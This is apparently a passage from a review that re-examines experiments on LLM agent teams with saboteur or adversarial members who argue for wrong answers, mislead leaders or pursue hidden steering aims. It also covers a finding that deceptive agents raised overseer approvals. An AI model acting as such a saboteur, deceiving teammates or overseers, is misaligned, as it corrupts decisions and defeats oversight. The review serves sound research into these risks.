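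Private answers depend on how the experimenter asks for them. In runs with three adversarial members, Huang and colleagues asked the honest members to answer from their own knowledge and the discussion, and 58.8% gave the false answer. When asked what they themselves believed, 53.1% of the same members gave it. Most of the effect remained after the wording changed, but a difference of a few percentage points between two studies could come from the wording alone.

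### How little a few runs can rule out

Pappu and colleagues conclude from their ranking experiments that a saboteur does minimal damage. They ran each condition three times in one of their two tasks, Lost at Sea, in which teams rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a yacht fire.

Invented numbers show how much uncertainty this leaves. Suppose three honest teams have ranking errors of 40, 46 and 52, and three teams with a saboteur have errors of 42, 48 and 54, where a higher number is worse. The averages are 46 and 48, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the runs are spread, is 6 in both conditions. A 95% confidence interval for the difference is

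2 ± 2.78 × √(6²/3 + 6²/3) = 2 ± 13.6,

where 2.78 is the multiplier for samples this small. The interval runs from −11.6 to 15.6. The results are therefore compatible with a saboteur that makes the rankings a third worse, and also with one that makes them a quarter better. With the same spread, it would take about 32 runs per condition to narrow the interval to 3 points either way.

Pappu and colleagues saw little damage across several team sizes and mixtures of models, which is better evidence than any single comparison of three runs. A confidence interval for all the runs together would show how large a loss the results rule out.

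Tests with right and wrong answers need large samples as well. If one team answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 78 of a different 100, the confidence interval for the difference is about −9 to 13 points. Even if no honest member flips on any of 20 questions, the true flip rate could be as high as 16%. Smith and colleagues used 100 runs per condition for most tasks, and calculate that the smallest effect this can reliably detect for a single pair of models is roughly 13 to 25 points. *Worse Together* (2026), a study of agent teams that serve several users, mostly uses 50 or 100 runs per condition to test personal assistants.

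Giving both teams the same questions reduces the uncertainty, because only the questions on which the teams differ add to it. The GPT-4.1 comparison has 78 differences in each direction among roughly 1,570 answers, which gives an interval of about 1.6 points either way. The interval should be somewhat wider, since several of those answers belong to the same question. Even so, this is much stronger evidence of no loss in accuracy than three runs could provide.

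Huang and colleagues compared honest members in a group of ten with an honest member left alone with the adversary. The false answer was adopted by 39.3% of those in the group and 45.6% of those alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but with ten questions for each combination of model and dataset, that doesn't show that the extra honest members gave no protection.

### Older models and short tasks

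*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) lists five flagship models: Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The experiments in this section used none of them.

| Experiment | Models | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Amayuelas and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three small open models | Mostly three |
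| Pappu and colleagues, sabotage runs | Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini | Several sizes |
| Nilayam and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and small models | Three |
| Huang and colleagues | Six models, including gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5-Flash | Mostly ten |
| Smith and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others | Two |

The DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 groups in *When Truth Is Distributed* are more recent than most of these, and one deceiver did them serious harm.

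Newer models could change the results in either direction. GPT-4o withstood the adversary better than the other models that Amayuelas and colleagues tried, so better models may be harder to mislead. They may also be better at misleading others, or may refuse to try. If an experimenter upgrades every member at once, an adversary that refuses to mislead could make the honest members look more resistant than they are, so the experimenter needs to upgrade the two roles separately. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that progress has not removed the problem. In their three oversight tasks, the instruction to deceive raised approvals by 31 points on average.

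Short question-and-answer tasks also leave out the history that members of a working team share and may trust. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an honest member that calculated a price of $4,210.78 and dismissed a malicious member's $4,738.42 as an arithmetic error. When the false correction came from the team's stored record of past successes, an honest member again calculated $4,210.78 but chose $4,738.42.

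Longer tasks give an adversarial member more time to influence the group, and often have no single right answer for the other members to defend. Smith and colleagues had two agents work on a research project with a shared forum, and gave one a hidden aim of steering the other in an unproductive direction. This raised by 21 points the rate at which the other agent changed course. The influence was much weaker in shorter conversations.

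In question-and-answer tests, honest members usually gain nothing from accepting a falsehood, but they may in real work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents in recent incidents may have been easier to influence because they were already misbehaving and the influence helped justify their misbehavior. The foundation knows of no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others.

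Short tasks can also exaggerate the danger. Members of the chatroom that Huang and colleagues built could rely only on their own knowledge and what the other members told them, whereas an agent with a search tool could look up where the painter was born.

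## Ranking tasks in which the team absorbed the sabotage

Discussion withstood sabotage best in two ranking exercises, where a saboteur apparently made little difference to the team's answer. Pappu and colleagues ran this test as part of a larger study of whether a team of agents can perform as well as its best member. They attribute their findings on both sabotage and expertise to the members' habit of compromising. The expertise finding is based on far more data, and the explanation fits it better.

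### How to score a ranking

In NASA Moon Survival, a team that has crash-landed on the Moon must rank 15 items by how much each would help the crew survive. Lost at Sea sets the same task after a yacht fire. Psychologists developed both exercises for human teams, and each has an official ranking, one from NASA and the other from the US Coast Guard. NASA puts oxygen first and a box of matches last, since a match won't burn on the Moon.

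A team's error is the total distance between its ranking and the official one. If r_i is the place the team gives item i, and e_i is the official place, then

error = Σ_i |r_i − e_i|.

A team that puts water fifth instead of second adds 3 to its error. A perfect ranking scores 0 and a reversed one scores 112, the maximum for 15 items. A random ranking scores about 75 on average.

Teams usually have four members, who each rank the items alone before four rounds of discussion. For these exercises, Pappu and colleagues built teams of two, four or eight agents from Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or an equal mixture of the two.

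### What teams did with an expert

Pappu and colleagues made one member an expert by giving it the official reasoning about how useful each item is. They compared the ranking that member produced alone with its team's ranking. In some runs they told the team which member was the expert.

They did the same with a third exercise, Student Body President, in which a team ranks four candidates. The shared facts point to the wrong ranking, and only the expert has the facts that correct it. The largest possible error is 8.

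| Average error | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Lost at Sea | 20 to 21 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Telling the team who the expert was helped in the election exercise but hardly at all in the survival exercises. The instructions explicitly told members to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a specific reason, and avoid averaging. In one conversation about the Moon, the expert refused to move a portable heating unit up the list because the crew had landed on the sunlit side and spacesuits regulate temperature. Another member praised both arguments and proposed eighth place as a compromise, although NASA ranks the unit thirteenth.

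The shortfall also appeared with newer models and harder questions. Teams that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 29% of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, while at least one member had the right answer on 46.5%. Pappu and colleagues report this as a shortfall of 37.6%. That figure comes from teams that didn't know which member was the expert, though the abstract presents it as a loss that occurs even when the team knows. Teams that did know answered 35% correctly, a shortfall of about 25%. The 46.5% is also a demanding standard, because no single member scored that high and it counts lucky guesses by any of the four.

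To find out why teams fell short, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in about 30 conversations per exercise, from runs in which the team knew who the expert was. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels. Teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises fell further short of the expert, with a correlation of 0.55 on the Moon exercise and 0.69 in the election. Teams whose non-experts deferred more came closer to matching the expert, with correlations of −0.44 and −0.68. In Lost at Sea, none of these correlations was statistically significant, and the one for compromise was 0.18.

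These figures don't prove that compromise caused the shortfall. A team that disagrees more with its expert has more occasions to propose a compromise, and may also produce a worse ranking for other reasons. The conversations also came from three mixtures of models, so a model that both compromises often and ranks badly could produce part of the correlation. Team size provides separate support for the idea that compromise dilutes the expert's view. Larger teams fell further short of the expert in all three exercises, whether or not they knew who the expert was, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.59. Dilution would have this effect because the expert's view is combined with seven others in a team of eight, but only three in a team of four.

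### One member with the worst possible ranking

Pappu and colleagues removed the expert for the sabotage test, so nobody on the team had the official reasoning to argue against the saboteur and its worst possible ranking. They considered the test reasonable without an expert because the team had members that already knew a good deal about survival.

The researchers tested the sabotage in both survival exercises, with several team sizes and mixtures of models, and describe the damage as "minimal performance degradation". They present the results in charts and don't state the size of the loss. With three runs per condition in Lost at Sea, they could have missed a sizeable loss.

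Compromise may have protected the teams by diluting the saboteur's ranking, but this is only a hypothesis. Pappu and colleagues labelled no conversations from the sabotage runs, so the evidence that members compromise comes from teams dealing with an expert. That evidence is also weak for Lost at Sea, one of the two exercises with a saboteur.

### How much averaging alone could protect a ranking

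Averaging would protect a ranking surprisingly well, because only the order of the averages matters. If three honest members rank five of the Moon items correctly and the saboteur reverses the list, the averages still put the items in the correct order.

| Item | Place given by each honest member | Place given by the saboteur | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 1 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Water | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
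| Rope | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Compass | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Matches | 5 | 1 | 4.0 |

The saboteur has pulled the averages closer together, but oxygen still comes first and matches last. When the team turns the averages back into a ranking, it gets the right one. The same happens with all 15 items. An item that belongs in place e has an average of

¾e + ¼(16 − e) = ½e + 4,

which still rises with e. A team of two, by contrast, would get the same average for every item and have nothing left to go on.

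More rounds wouldn't help the saboteur in this example. When members write out a fresh ranking after every round, any shift too small to change the order is lost, so they return to the correct order and the saboteur has to start again. If the answer is a number, small shifts add up, and repeated averaging brings the group to a stubborn member's estimate.

The saboteur can do damage where the honest members are unsure. Suppose all three honest members rank the stellar map seventh and the heating unit tenth, while NASA ranks them third and thirteenth. The saboteur, who reverses NASA's list, ranks the map thirteenth and the heating unit third. The averages are 8.5 for the map and 8.25 for the heating unit, so the team ranks the heating unit above the map. In a team of four whose honest members agree, the reversed list can swap two items only if NASA's ranks for them are more than three times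 as far apart as the honest members' ranks.

Real teams make many such errors and their members disagree, so simple averaging should lead to some loss in performance. That loss could be small enough to look minimal in a chart, so dilution is a plausible explanation, but at least two others would produce much the same result.

### Rejection of an absurd ranking

The honest members may have ignored the saboteur because they could tell from ordinary knowledge that its ranking was ridiculous. If so, its influence was close to zero, and averaging played no part in limiting it.

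A saboteur who submits a moderately wrong ranking instead of an extreme one should do less damage to a team that averages its members' rankings, because the average shifts less. The moderate ranking should do more damage to a team that rejects implausible claims, if the team fails to recognise it as sabotage. Pappu and colleagues gave their saboteur only the worst possible ranking, so their results can't be used to determine whether the team was averaging or rejecting.

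A moderate lie could do considerable harm. In the conversation about the heating unit, honest members already wanted to move it up the list because the Moon has extreme temperatures. A saboteur could leave oxygen and water at the top and argue only for the heating unit. Moving the unit from thirteenth place to third in an otherwise perfect ranking would put it ten places too high and ten other items one place too low. The total error would be 20, more than the expert's average error of 15 when it ranked the Moon items alone.

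The attack may also have been weak. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini are small models by the standards of 2026, and an agent that has to defend a reversed list might soften it, give up or argue for it unconvincingly. Labeling the sabotage conversations would show how often this happened.

### The last step of the procedure

The way the team made its final decision could also have protected it. If members vote on complete rankings, a single hostile vote has almost no effect, because two honest members that agree on a ranking can outvote it. The vote would keep the saboteur's ranking out of the result even if nobody had rejected or diluted it during the discussion, but it would not remove the saboteur's influence on the other members.

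Pappu and colleagues describe this step differently in different versions of their paper. The later version uses a majority vote. In the February 2026 preprint, a randomly chosen member states what it believes to be the team's consensus. Every member is equally likely to be chosen, so in a team of four the saboteur states the consensus in a quarter of the runs.

A saboteur that used this chance to submit the worst ranking would greatly increase the team's average error. If the error is normally 40, for example, one run in four at 112 would raise the average to 58. Minimal degradation therefore suggests that the saboteur didn't submit the final ranking, or that it reported the consensus faithfully when it did. Luck could also explain the result in a single set of three runs, since the procedure would pass over the saboteur in all three 42% of the time, but it is a poor explanation for a whole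 series of conditions.

Pappu and colleagues report minimal damage at every team size, which rejection would explain more easily than dilution. Members can dismiss an absurd list in a team of any size. If dilution limited the harm, the saboteur should have done the most damage in the smallest teams, just as experts lost the most influence in the largest. But with so few runs, a moderate difference between small and large teams would be hard to detect.

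Every member already gives a ranking before the discussion starts, so a better check could ask the honest members for another private ranking at the end and compare the two. Their rankings should have moved part of the way towards the saboteur's under averaging, but hardly at all under rejection. If they moved and the team's answer stayed good, the vote was responsible for the good answer.

### Earlier experiments with agents that average

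Agents did average their numbers in an older experiment, but they had no reason to do anything else. Chen and colleagues gave copies of GPT-3.5 random numbers between 0 and 100 and asked them to reach the same number, without recommending a method. In each round, every agent saw the others' numbers, briefly explained its reasoning and chose a new number. Over 2,400 runs with two to eight agents, the final number was usually close to the average of the starting numbers, and it varied less between runs in larger groups.

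No number in this task was better than any other, so averaging was a sensible way to agree. Agents that rank survival items, by contrast, have reasons to prefer one answer, and they may judge a proposal by how well it fits what they know. The experiment supports one part of the dilution hypothesis by showing that agents can average without being told to, but it doesn't show that they do so when a member proposes something they have reason to reject.

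The other part, that averaging protects the group, fits these results less well. In one run, an agent that had not been told to mislead anyone mistakenly thought the others were all about to move to 81. It moved there itself, and the others gradually followed. When Chen and colleagues told one of two agents to be stubborn and the other to be easily swayed, the easily swayed agent moved to the stubborn one's number. In groups of ten with several stubborn agents, the members sometimes split into two clusters and never agreed.

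### Harmful agents in pairs

Pappu and colleagues also cite *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chern, Fan and Liu, 2024) when they argue that discussion dilutes a hostile contribution. Chern, Fan and Liu measured a different outcome, which was whether agents write offensive or dangerous replies. They used 100 requests that people had written to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help with taking revenge, drawn from a larger collection. Agents answered, read a partner's answer and revised their own twice. Some had instructions to be harmless, while others had prompts that made harmful replies more likely.

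A classifier then scored each reply by the probability that it was offensive. Chern and colleagues used models from the Llama-2 and GPT-3 families, all long out of date. "Harmful Llama" in the table is a Llama model that others had retrained to remove its safety training.

| Agent | Partner | Score of first reply | Score after two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Llama | None, reviews its own reply | 0.62 | 0.53 |
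| Harmful Llama | Another harmful Llama | 0.62 | 0.52 to 0.53 |
| Harmful Llama | Harmless Llama | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Harmless Llama | Harmful Llama | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3 model without special instructions | Harmful copy of the same model | 0.20 | 0.67 |

A harmless partner improved the harmful Llama's score from 0.62 to 0.43 (lower is better). About half of that improvement also occurred when the harmful agent reviewed its own reply or talked to another harmful agent, so only the rest can be attributed to the harmless partner. Meanwhile, the harmless Llama's score worsened by 0.08. Chern and colleagues conclude that good influence was stronger than bad influence in their experiment, but that this depends on the model and its instructions.

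The GPT-3 pair did not absorb the harmful agent's influence. An agent that began with mostly acceptable replies was writing mostly offensive ones after two revisions, and its harmful partner also became worse, going from 0.67 to 0.83. A pair has no majority to outweigh one member, and each agent's final reply counted separately, so no decision rule could filter out a bad one.

This experiment therefore can't support the claim that a team's majority protects its answer. The harmful agents also had no secret aim of misleading a partner. They wrote bad replies, and their improvement counts as a success in the results. A team would benefit if a saboteur became more honest over a discussion, but in most sabotage experiments the adversarial member is told to hold its position. Only the effect on the other agent carries over to a sabotaged team, and that effect was harmful in both mixed pairs in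 the table.

### Does using an expert make a team easier to sabotage?

Pappu and colleagues propose a fundamental trade-off. A team that compromises wastes its expert's knowledge but resists a saboteur, and it would lose some of that resistance if it deferred to the expert instead. If this is right, training agents to make better use of experts could make groups of them easier to mislead.

The trade-off between limiting a saboteur and using an expert's knowledge is unavoidable if a member's influence doesn't depend on what it says, because any weighting that helps an expert would also help a saboteur in the same position. With equal weights, either would have a quarter of the influence in a team of four and an eighth in a team of eight. The larger team is better protected against a saboteur but wastes more of an expert's knowledge.

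Members that can judge an argument are in a better position. The expert on the Moon could explain why the crew didn't need a heater, and the others could check that explanation against what they knew about spacesuits. A saboteur that wants matches at the top has no comparable explanation. A team that weighed such reasons properly could follow the expert and ignore the saboteur. Pappu and colleagues cite studies in which human teams performed as well as their expert once they knew who the expert was, so group discussion doesn't have to waste expertise.

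But judging arguments protects a team only to the extent that its members know the subject. Some of NASA's answers are surprising, and an expert defending one can sound less convincing than a saboteur defending a common mistake. A team that rejects whatever seems implausible would then reject the expert's answer. This is still a trade-off between using expertise and resisting sabotage, but it comes from the members' ignorance, and adding equally ignorant members wouldn't make the team any safer.

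Labeling one member as the expert could make sabotage even more damaging. Under the instructions that named the expert, the others had to adopt its complete ranking as a starting point. A team that followed them closely would have come near the expert's error of 15 on the Moon exercise. If the label had gone to a saboteur with a reversed list, the team would have started with an error of 112, and the honest members would have had to argue for corrections. They might well manage that with a list so absurd, but a saboteur's list would be harder to correct if it were plausible.

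Pappu and colleagues didn't run that test, and they tested the two sides of the trade-off on different runs. Their correlations link compromise to worse use of experts, but no measurement links it to better defence against saboteurs. An experimenter could test the trade-off directly by making the same teams more or less willing to compromise, then giving them an expert in some runs and a saboteur in others. If the trade-off is real, teams should do better with the expert and worse with the saboteur when they are less willing to compromise. If they do better with the expert and no worse with the saboteur, the two findings have separate causes.

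## Debates in which one member argues for a wrong answer

In some tests with multiple-choice questions, one adversarial member has done far more damage than in the ranking exercises, though a few models were hardly swayed. A team ranking items can compromise with the adversarial member and still end up with nearly the right order. A multiple-choice question doesn't allow a compromise, and in a group of three the adversarial member needs to persuade only one other member to have a majority.

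### Three copies of one model

Amayuelas and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024, and later studies of sabotaged debates routinely cite it. Three copies of one model debated each question and revised their answers twice, with one copy assigned to defend a wrong answer. The questions came from MMLU (a general exam covering 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and Scalr (Supreme Court cases).

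In one debate, the question is why programs written in C and C++ are prone to buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Both honest copies of GPT-3.5 correctly answer that some standard functions don't check the length of the text they handle. The adversarial copy argues that the cause is a missing check on external memory. After reading this, one honest member switches to the wrong option, calling it "more encompassing". The other keeps the correct answer for a round, but is then outnumbered two to one and switches as well.

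This happened often with GPT-3.5 and seldom with GPT-4o.

| Majority answer right | GPT-3.5, first round | GPT-3.5, last round | GPT-4o, first round | GPT-4o, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.2% | 21.6% | 57.4% | 60.0% |
| MMLU | 55.6% | 26.0% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| MedMCQA | 43.2% | 23.2% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| Scalr | 43.6% | 21.4% | 58.1% | 66.9% |

Three small open models lost between 9 and 25 points of accuracy. The adversarial member votes in both rounds, so its vote alone can't explain these drops. On TruthfulQA, the honest copies of GPT-3.5 fell from 55.5% correct to 28.3%, while their agreement with the adversarial member rose from 23% to 63%.

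The paper's best-known figure, a fall in accuracy of 10% to almost 40%, comes from comparing attacked groups with honest ones, so it includes the effect of the adversary's own wrong vote. That effect can be large in a group of three. Amayuelas and colleagues calculate that if members are independently right 80% of the time, replacing one with an adversary lowers the majority's accuracy from 89.6% to 64%, even if the adversary persuades nobody.

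With GPT-4o, agreement with the adversarial member fell on all four sets of questions, but this is weak evidence that the honest members resisted it. The adversary, also a copy of GPT-4o, often gave right answers when it was supposed to argue for wrong ones. On MMLU it answered 33% of the questions correctly in the first round and 16% in the last. As it switched from right answers to wrong ones, it stopped agreeing with honest members who had kept their answers. On every set except TruthfulQA, the adversary's own accuracy fell by more than agreement did. The honest members' accuracy is better evidence. It slipped from 85.0% to 83.5% on MMLU and rose by 5 points on Scalr, but it fell by 7 points on the medical questions.

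### More members, more rounds, better arguments

Extra rounds did not protect the honest members. Amayuelas and colleagues let groups of three debate TruthfulQA questions for up to nine rounds, and members that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger groups, with up to six members, were right more often, but their accuracy still fell by a similar proportion from round to round. The additional members seem to have reduced the weight of the adversary's vote without making its arguments less persuasive.

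Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, also conclude that more members or rounds don't reliably help. They report that one adversarial member lowered accuracy by 10–40% and raised consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. Debate can produce false consensus even without an adversary. Batra and Thukral (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found that debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, compared with having members only reconsider their own work.

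Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *When Allies Turn Foes*, reach a different conclusion about group size. In their groups of one adversarial member and one to five honest members, resistance generally rose with the number of honest members. Their index of resistance is higher when fewer honest answers match the adversary's and when the first switch to the adversary's answer comes later. The index excludes members that started with that answer.

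The two studies may conflict because they used different questions. Amayuelas and colleagues tested group size on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answer is often a misconception that several copies of a model share. Zhang and colleagues mostly used exam and common-sense questions in the corresponding test, so an extra honest member was perhaps more likely to add another right answer. The index may also contribute to the conflict, because it counts a member as having resisted even if it switches from the right answer to a wrong one other than the adversary's. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

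Zhang and colleagues also kept the adversary out of some discussions until the honest members had agreed. The adversary then persuaded fewer of them, which suggests that members are easiest to persuade while they still see disagreement among themselves.

An adversary with a more convincing argument sometimes did more harm. When Amayuelas and colleagues had the adversary send whichever of several drafts another model rated most convincing, GPT-4o groups lost 5.0 points on TruthfulQA over the discussion instead of gaining 2.6, and GPT-3.5 groups lost 32.4 points instead of 25.6. Giving the adversary background reading on the question made little difference. Kraidia and colleagues report that both methods can strengthen an attack, and that even poor-quality background reading can do so because it makes a flawed argument look credible.

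These findings seem to contradict Nilayam and colleagues, who found no steady trend when they varied the quality of the adversary's argument. Their explanation is that the questions were mathematical and the wrong answers were easy to check, so a competent reader could find the error even in a longer derivation.

Compromised members can change a group's answer through their own votes, without persuading many honest members. *MADBench* (2026) describes groups of five in which three compromised members all gave the same wrong answer. The attack changed the group's final answer in 28.3% of cases, but no more than 3.26% of the honest members that started out right ended up wrong, so most of the changes must have come from the compromised members' votes. The paper suggests that more careful arguments and evidence might convert more members.

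### An outsider that teaches or misleads

Nilayam and colleagues compared groups that each had two copies of Llama and differed only in the third member. Each group attempted 262 hard mathematics problems three times. In each attempt, the members answered once alone and then revised their answers four times. The figures below are for the two Llama copies, except in the first row, which covers an all-Llama group.

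| Third member | First answers right | After one exchange | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama copy | 44.3% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 69.8% | 71.1% |
| Adversarial gpt-oss-120b | 43.7% | 34.2% | 21.8% |

The honest outsider helped almost entirely in a single exchange, while the adversarial outsider kept doing harm for another two rounds. One possible reason is that members accept a correct derivation immediately or not at all, whereas a member that persists with a wrong answer gains an ally each time another member switches to it. A Llama copy that resisted at first might then face two members with the same wrong answer.

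GPT-4.1 was much steadier on the same problems. Its copies had final scores of 74.8% on their own, 81.4% with an honest gpt-oss-120b and 74.5% with an adversarial one. Two very small models tested on school arithmetic were between these extremes, with final scores of 40.1% in the uniform group, 43.7% with an honest outsider and 33.2% with an adversarial one.

The adversary can do harm without being a stronger or different model. With a hostile copy of Llama in the group, the flip rate rose from 13.6% to 30.8%. A hostile copy of GPT-4.1 barely changed that model's flip rate on the mathematics problems, from 8.7% to 9.1%, but raised it from 0.4% to 7.3% on SciBench, a set of scientific problems. The effect was harder to see on the mathematics problems because GPT-4.1 was already abandoning many right answers there without an adversary.

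### A rate that hides the damage

Nilayam and colleagues put more weight on another measure, the harmful-revision rate. They look at every case in which an honest member changes its answer after the first exchange, and calculate

harmful-revision rate = changes that end in a wrong answer / all changes.

For the Llama copies, this rate was 89% in the uniform group, 35% with the honest outsider and 90% with the adversarial one. The adversary cut Llama's final accuracy in half, but the rate was almost the same as in the uniform group and so did not reflect that harm.

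The share of changes that end in a wrong answer does not show the damage the adversary does, because it ignores how often members change their answers. Llama copies changed 12.3% of their answers in the uniform group and 44.2% with the adversary. Changes to a wrong answer therefore rose from 11.0% to 39.8% of all answers, although their share of all changes stayed about the same.

There is a further problem with the word "harmful". Nilayam and colleagues also count a change from one wrong answer to another, which leaves the member no worse off than before. They don't report how many changes were of this kind, but the accuracy figures allow an estimate:

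accuracy after = accuracy before + corrected answers − spoiled answers.

With the adversarial outsider, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 34.2%. Members corrected 4.4% of answers, so they must have changed about 13.9% from right to wrong. The same calculation gives very different results for the other groups.

| Third member | Changed to right | Changed to wrong | Right before the change (estimate) | Harmful-revision rate |
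|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama copy | 1.3% | 11.0% | 3.6% | 89% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 27.3% | 14.8% | 1.3% | 35% |
| Adversarial gpt-oss-120b | 4.4% | 39.8% | 13.9% | 90% |

These estimates are rough because Nilayam and colleagues exclude unreadable answers when counting changes but may include them in the accuracy figures. Even so, Llama copies seem to have abandoned about four times as many right answers for wrong ones with the adversary as without it. With the honest outsider, around nine in ten of the "harmful" changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

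The choice of measure also affects practical advice. Suppose a developer can add an outsider but doesn't know whether it is honest. Using the harmful-revision rate, Nilayam and colleagues calculate that adding it to the Llama group pays off unless the chance that it is hostile exceeds 98.4%. With final accuracy instead, the break-even chance q satisfies

(1 − q) × 71.1 + q × 21.8 = 41.8,

which gives q = 59%. For the small models the figure drops from 76.5% to 34%, and for GPT-4.1 it rises from 87.6% to 96%. The developer of a Llama group could tolerate considerable suspicion about the newcomer, but nothing like near certainty that it was hostile. Nilayam and colleagues add that the threshold should be lower for anyone who minds a new error more than a missed correction.

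### Model diversity as a defence

An honest member running a different model can help a group that already contains an adversary. Nilayam and colleagues started with two honest copies of Llama and one hostile copy. When they replaced one of the honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b, the flip rate fell from 30.8% to 6.1%. For GPT-4.1, the same replacement lowered the rate from 9.1% to 5.4% on mathematics and from 7.3% to 2.6% on SciBench.

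Part of the improvement comes from replacing a vulnerable member with a stronger one, since the flip rate is based on the answers of the two honest members, including the newcomer. This can't account for the whole drop, though. At least one of the two Llama copies gave way on 30.8% of questions, so their individual rates must average at least 15.4%. If the remaining copy were no better protected than before, the group's rate would be about 15.4% or more even if the newcomer never gave way. The actual rate was 6.1%. The two rates cover slightly different sets of questions, but the remaining Llama copy probably did benefit.

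Whether it benefited from diversity is less clear, because gpt-oss-120b appears to be much better at these problems than Llama, and the experiment didn't include a different but equally good outsider. Adding weaker models can make a group do worse than its best member alone, even when every member is honest. *SLMJury* (2026), which had small models judge answers to problems, found that a 4-billion-parameter model scored 87.8% alone, while the best mixed group, in which it debated with two weaker models, scored 84.5%.

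The most plausible explanation for the Llama result is that the group gained a member that was usually right and could show why. A developer who knew that gpt-oss-120b was so much better could ask it directly instead. Diversity is more useful as a defence when nobody knows which model will be right, but that case still needs testing against an adversary.

### Answers that can be calculated

If a correct derivation is the best protection, groups should be safest on problems whose answer anyone can work out. Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*. In their groups, a leader consults advisers and then decides alone, so the members do not debate as equals. In the basic version, the leader is GPT-4o mini, and its only adviser tries to mislead it.

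The leader has to find the pressure loss in a pipe 10 metres long and 0.1 metres wide, with water moving at 0.01 metres per second. The formula is

ΔP = f × (L/D) × ρv²/2,

where L is the length, D the diameter, ρ the density of water, v its speed and f a friction factor. For slow, smooth flow, f is 64/Re, where Re, the Reynolds number, is about 1,000 here. So

ΔP = 0.064 × 100 × 0.05 = 0.32 pascals.

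The adviser claims that f is always 25/Re, which gives 0.125 pascals. Its arithmetic is flawless.

The leader accepted the false answer in 43.3% of runs even when its instructions included a warning about misleading advice, and in every run without the warning. Leaders not instructed to be concise rejected the false answer more often, in up to 87% of runs. Wiesmeier and colleagues assume that these leaders are more likely to solve the problem themselves before considering the advice.

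When all the advisers were honest, the warning led to more discussions ending without a decision, apparently because the leader kept looking for a saboteur.

Other problems show which errors get through.

| Problem | False advice | Leader misled |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying matrices | Wrong product | 7% |
| Bending of a beam | Formula for a square or triangular beam | Under 10% |
| Crossing every edge of a graph once | Wrong starting point | Under 10% |
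| Crossing every edge of a graph once | Wrong path | 40% |
| Pressure loss in a pipe | Wrong friction factor | 43% |
| Division | Result off by about a rounding error | 50% |

With the beam, the leader was misled significantly more often when the adviser used the right kind of formula but for bending about the wrong axis. Each version had only about 30 runs, so a gap like that between 40% and 50% means little. The larger differences are convincing and depend on how closely the false answer resembles the true one. The division result is the least worrying, since a rounding error would seldom matter in practice.

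The leader was never misled when an honest adviser spoke before the misleading one, but was misled either 30% or 46.7% of the time when the honest adviser spoke afterwards, depending on which of two figures in the paper is correct.

### When a correct member can prove its case

The pipe problem shows that not every calculable answer is provable. Both sides calculate correctly but disagree about a constant that the leader either remembers or doesn't. An honest adviser could derive 64/Re from the physics of slow flow, but that would convince only a listener able to follow the derivation. A listener who doubts a matrix product can redo a few multiplications. The birthplace of a minor painter, as in the chatroom that Huang and colleagues built, cannot be derived.

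Even an easy check protects only the members that perform it. Tracing a proposed path through a graph shows whether it crosses each edge once, yet GPT-4o mini accepted a wrong path in 40% of runs. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that groups reasoning from long texts were easier to mislead than groups answering from their own knowledge, even though a member can prove a point by citing the passage. Finding and weighing the relevant passages takes more work than recalling a fact.

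Batra and Thukral provide some evidence that members often decide before they have worked through an argument. They made Qwen3.5-9B choose an answer before it wrote any reasons, and looked at the cases in which it went on to change its previous answer. In debates, the forced choice matched the final answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when the model merely reconsidered its own work. Much of the decision to switch in a debate therefore seems to come from reading the others' messages, before the model writes its reasoning. The model could still do some checking internally as it reads, so this doesn't prove that members switch without any checking.

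Being right does help in honest debates. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, debate questions about cause and effect. When they started out disagreeing, debate was far more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five copies of GPT-4o. After accounting for how many members backed each answer, it found that corrections outnumbered harmful switches when one of the other members held the right answer.

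This advantage shrinks when the listeners are weak or the correct member is outnumbered. *SLMJury* reports that in debates among three copies of a small model, wrong arguments swayed the correct member in 35–40% of the cases that began with a disagreement. The procedure required members to criticise their own verdicts, and a correct member facing two opponents became less confident in its verdict.

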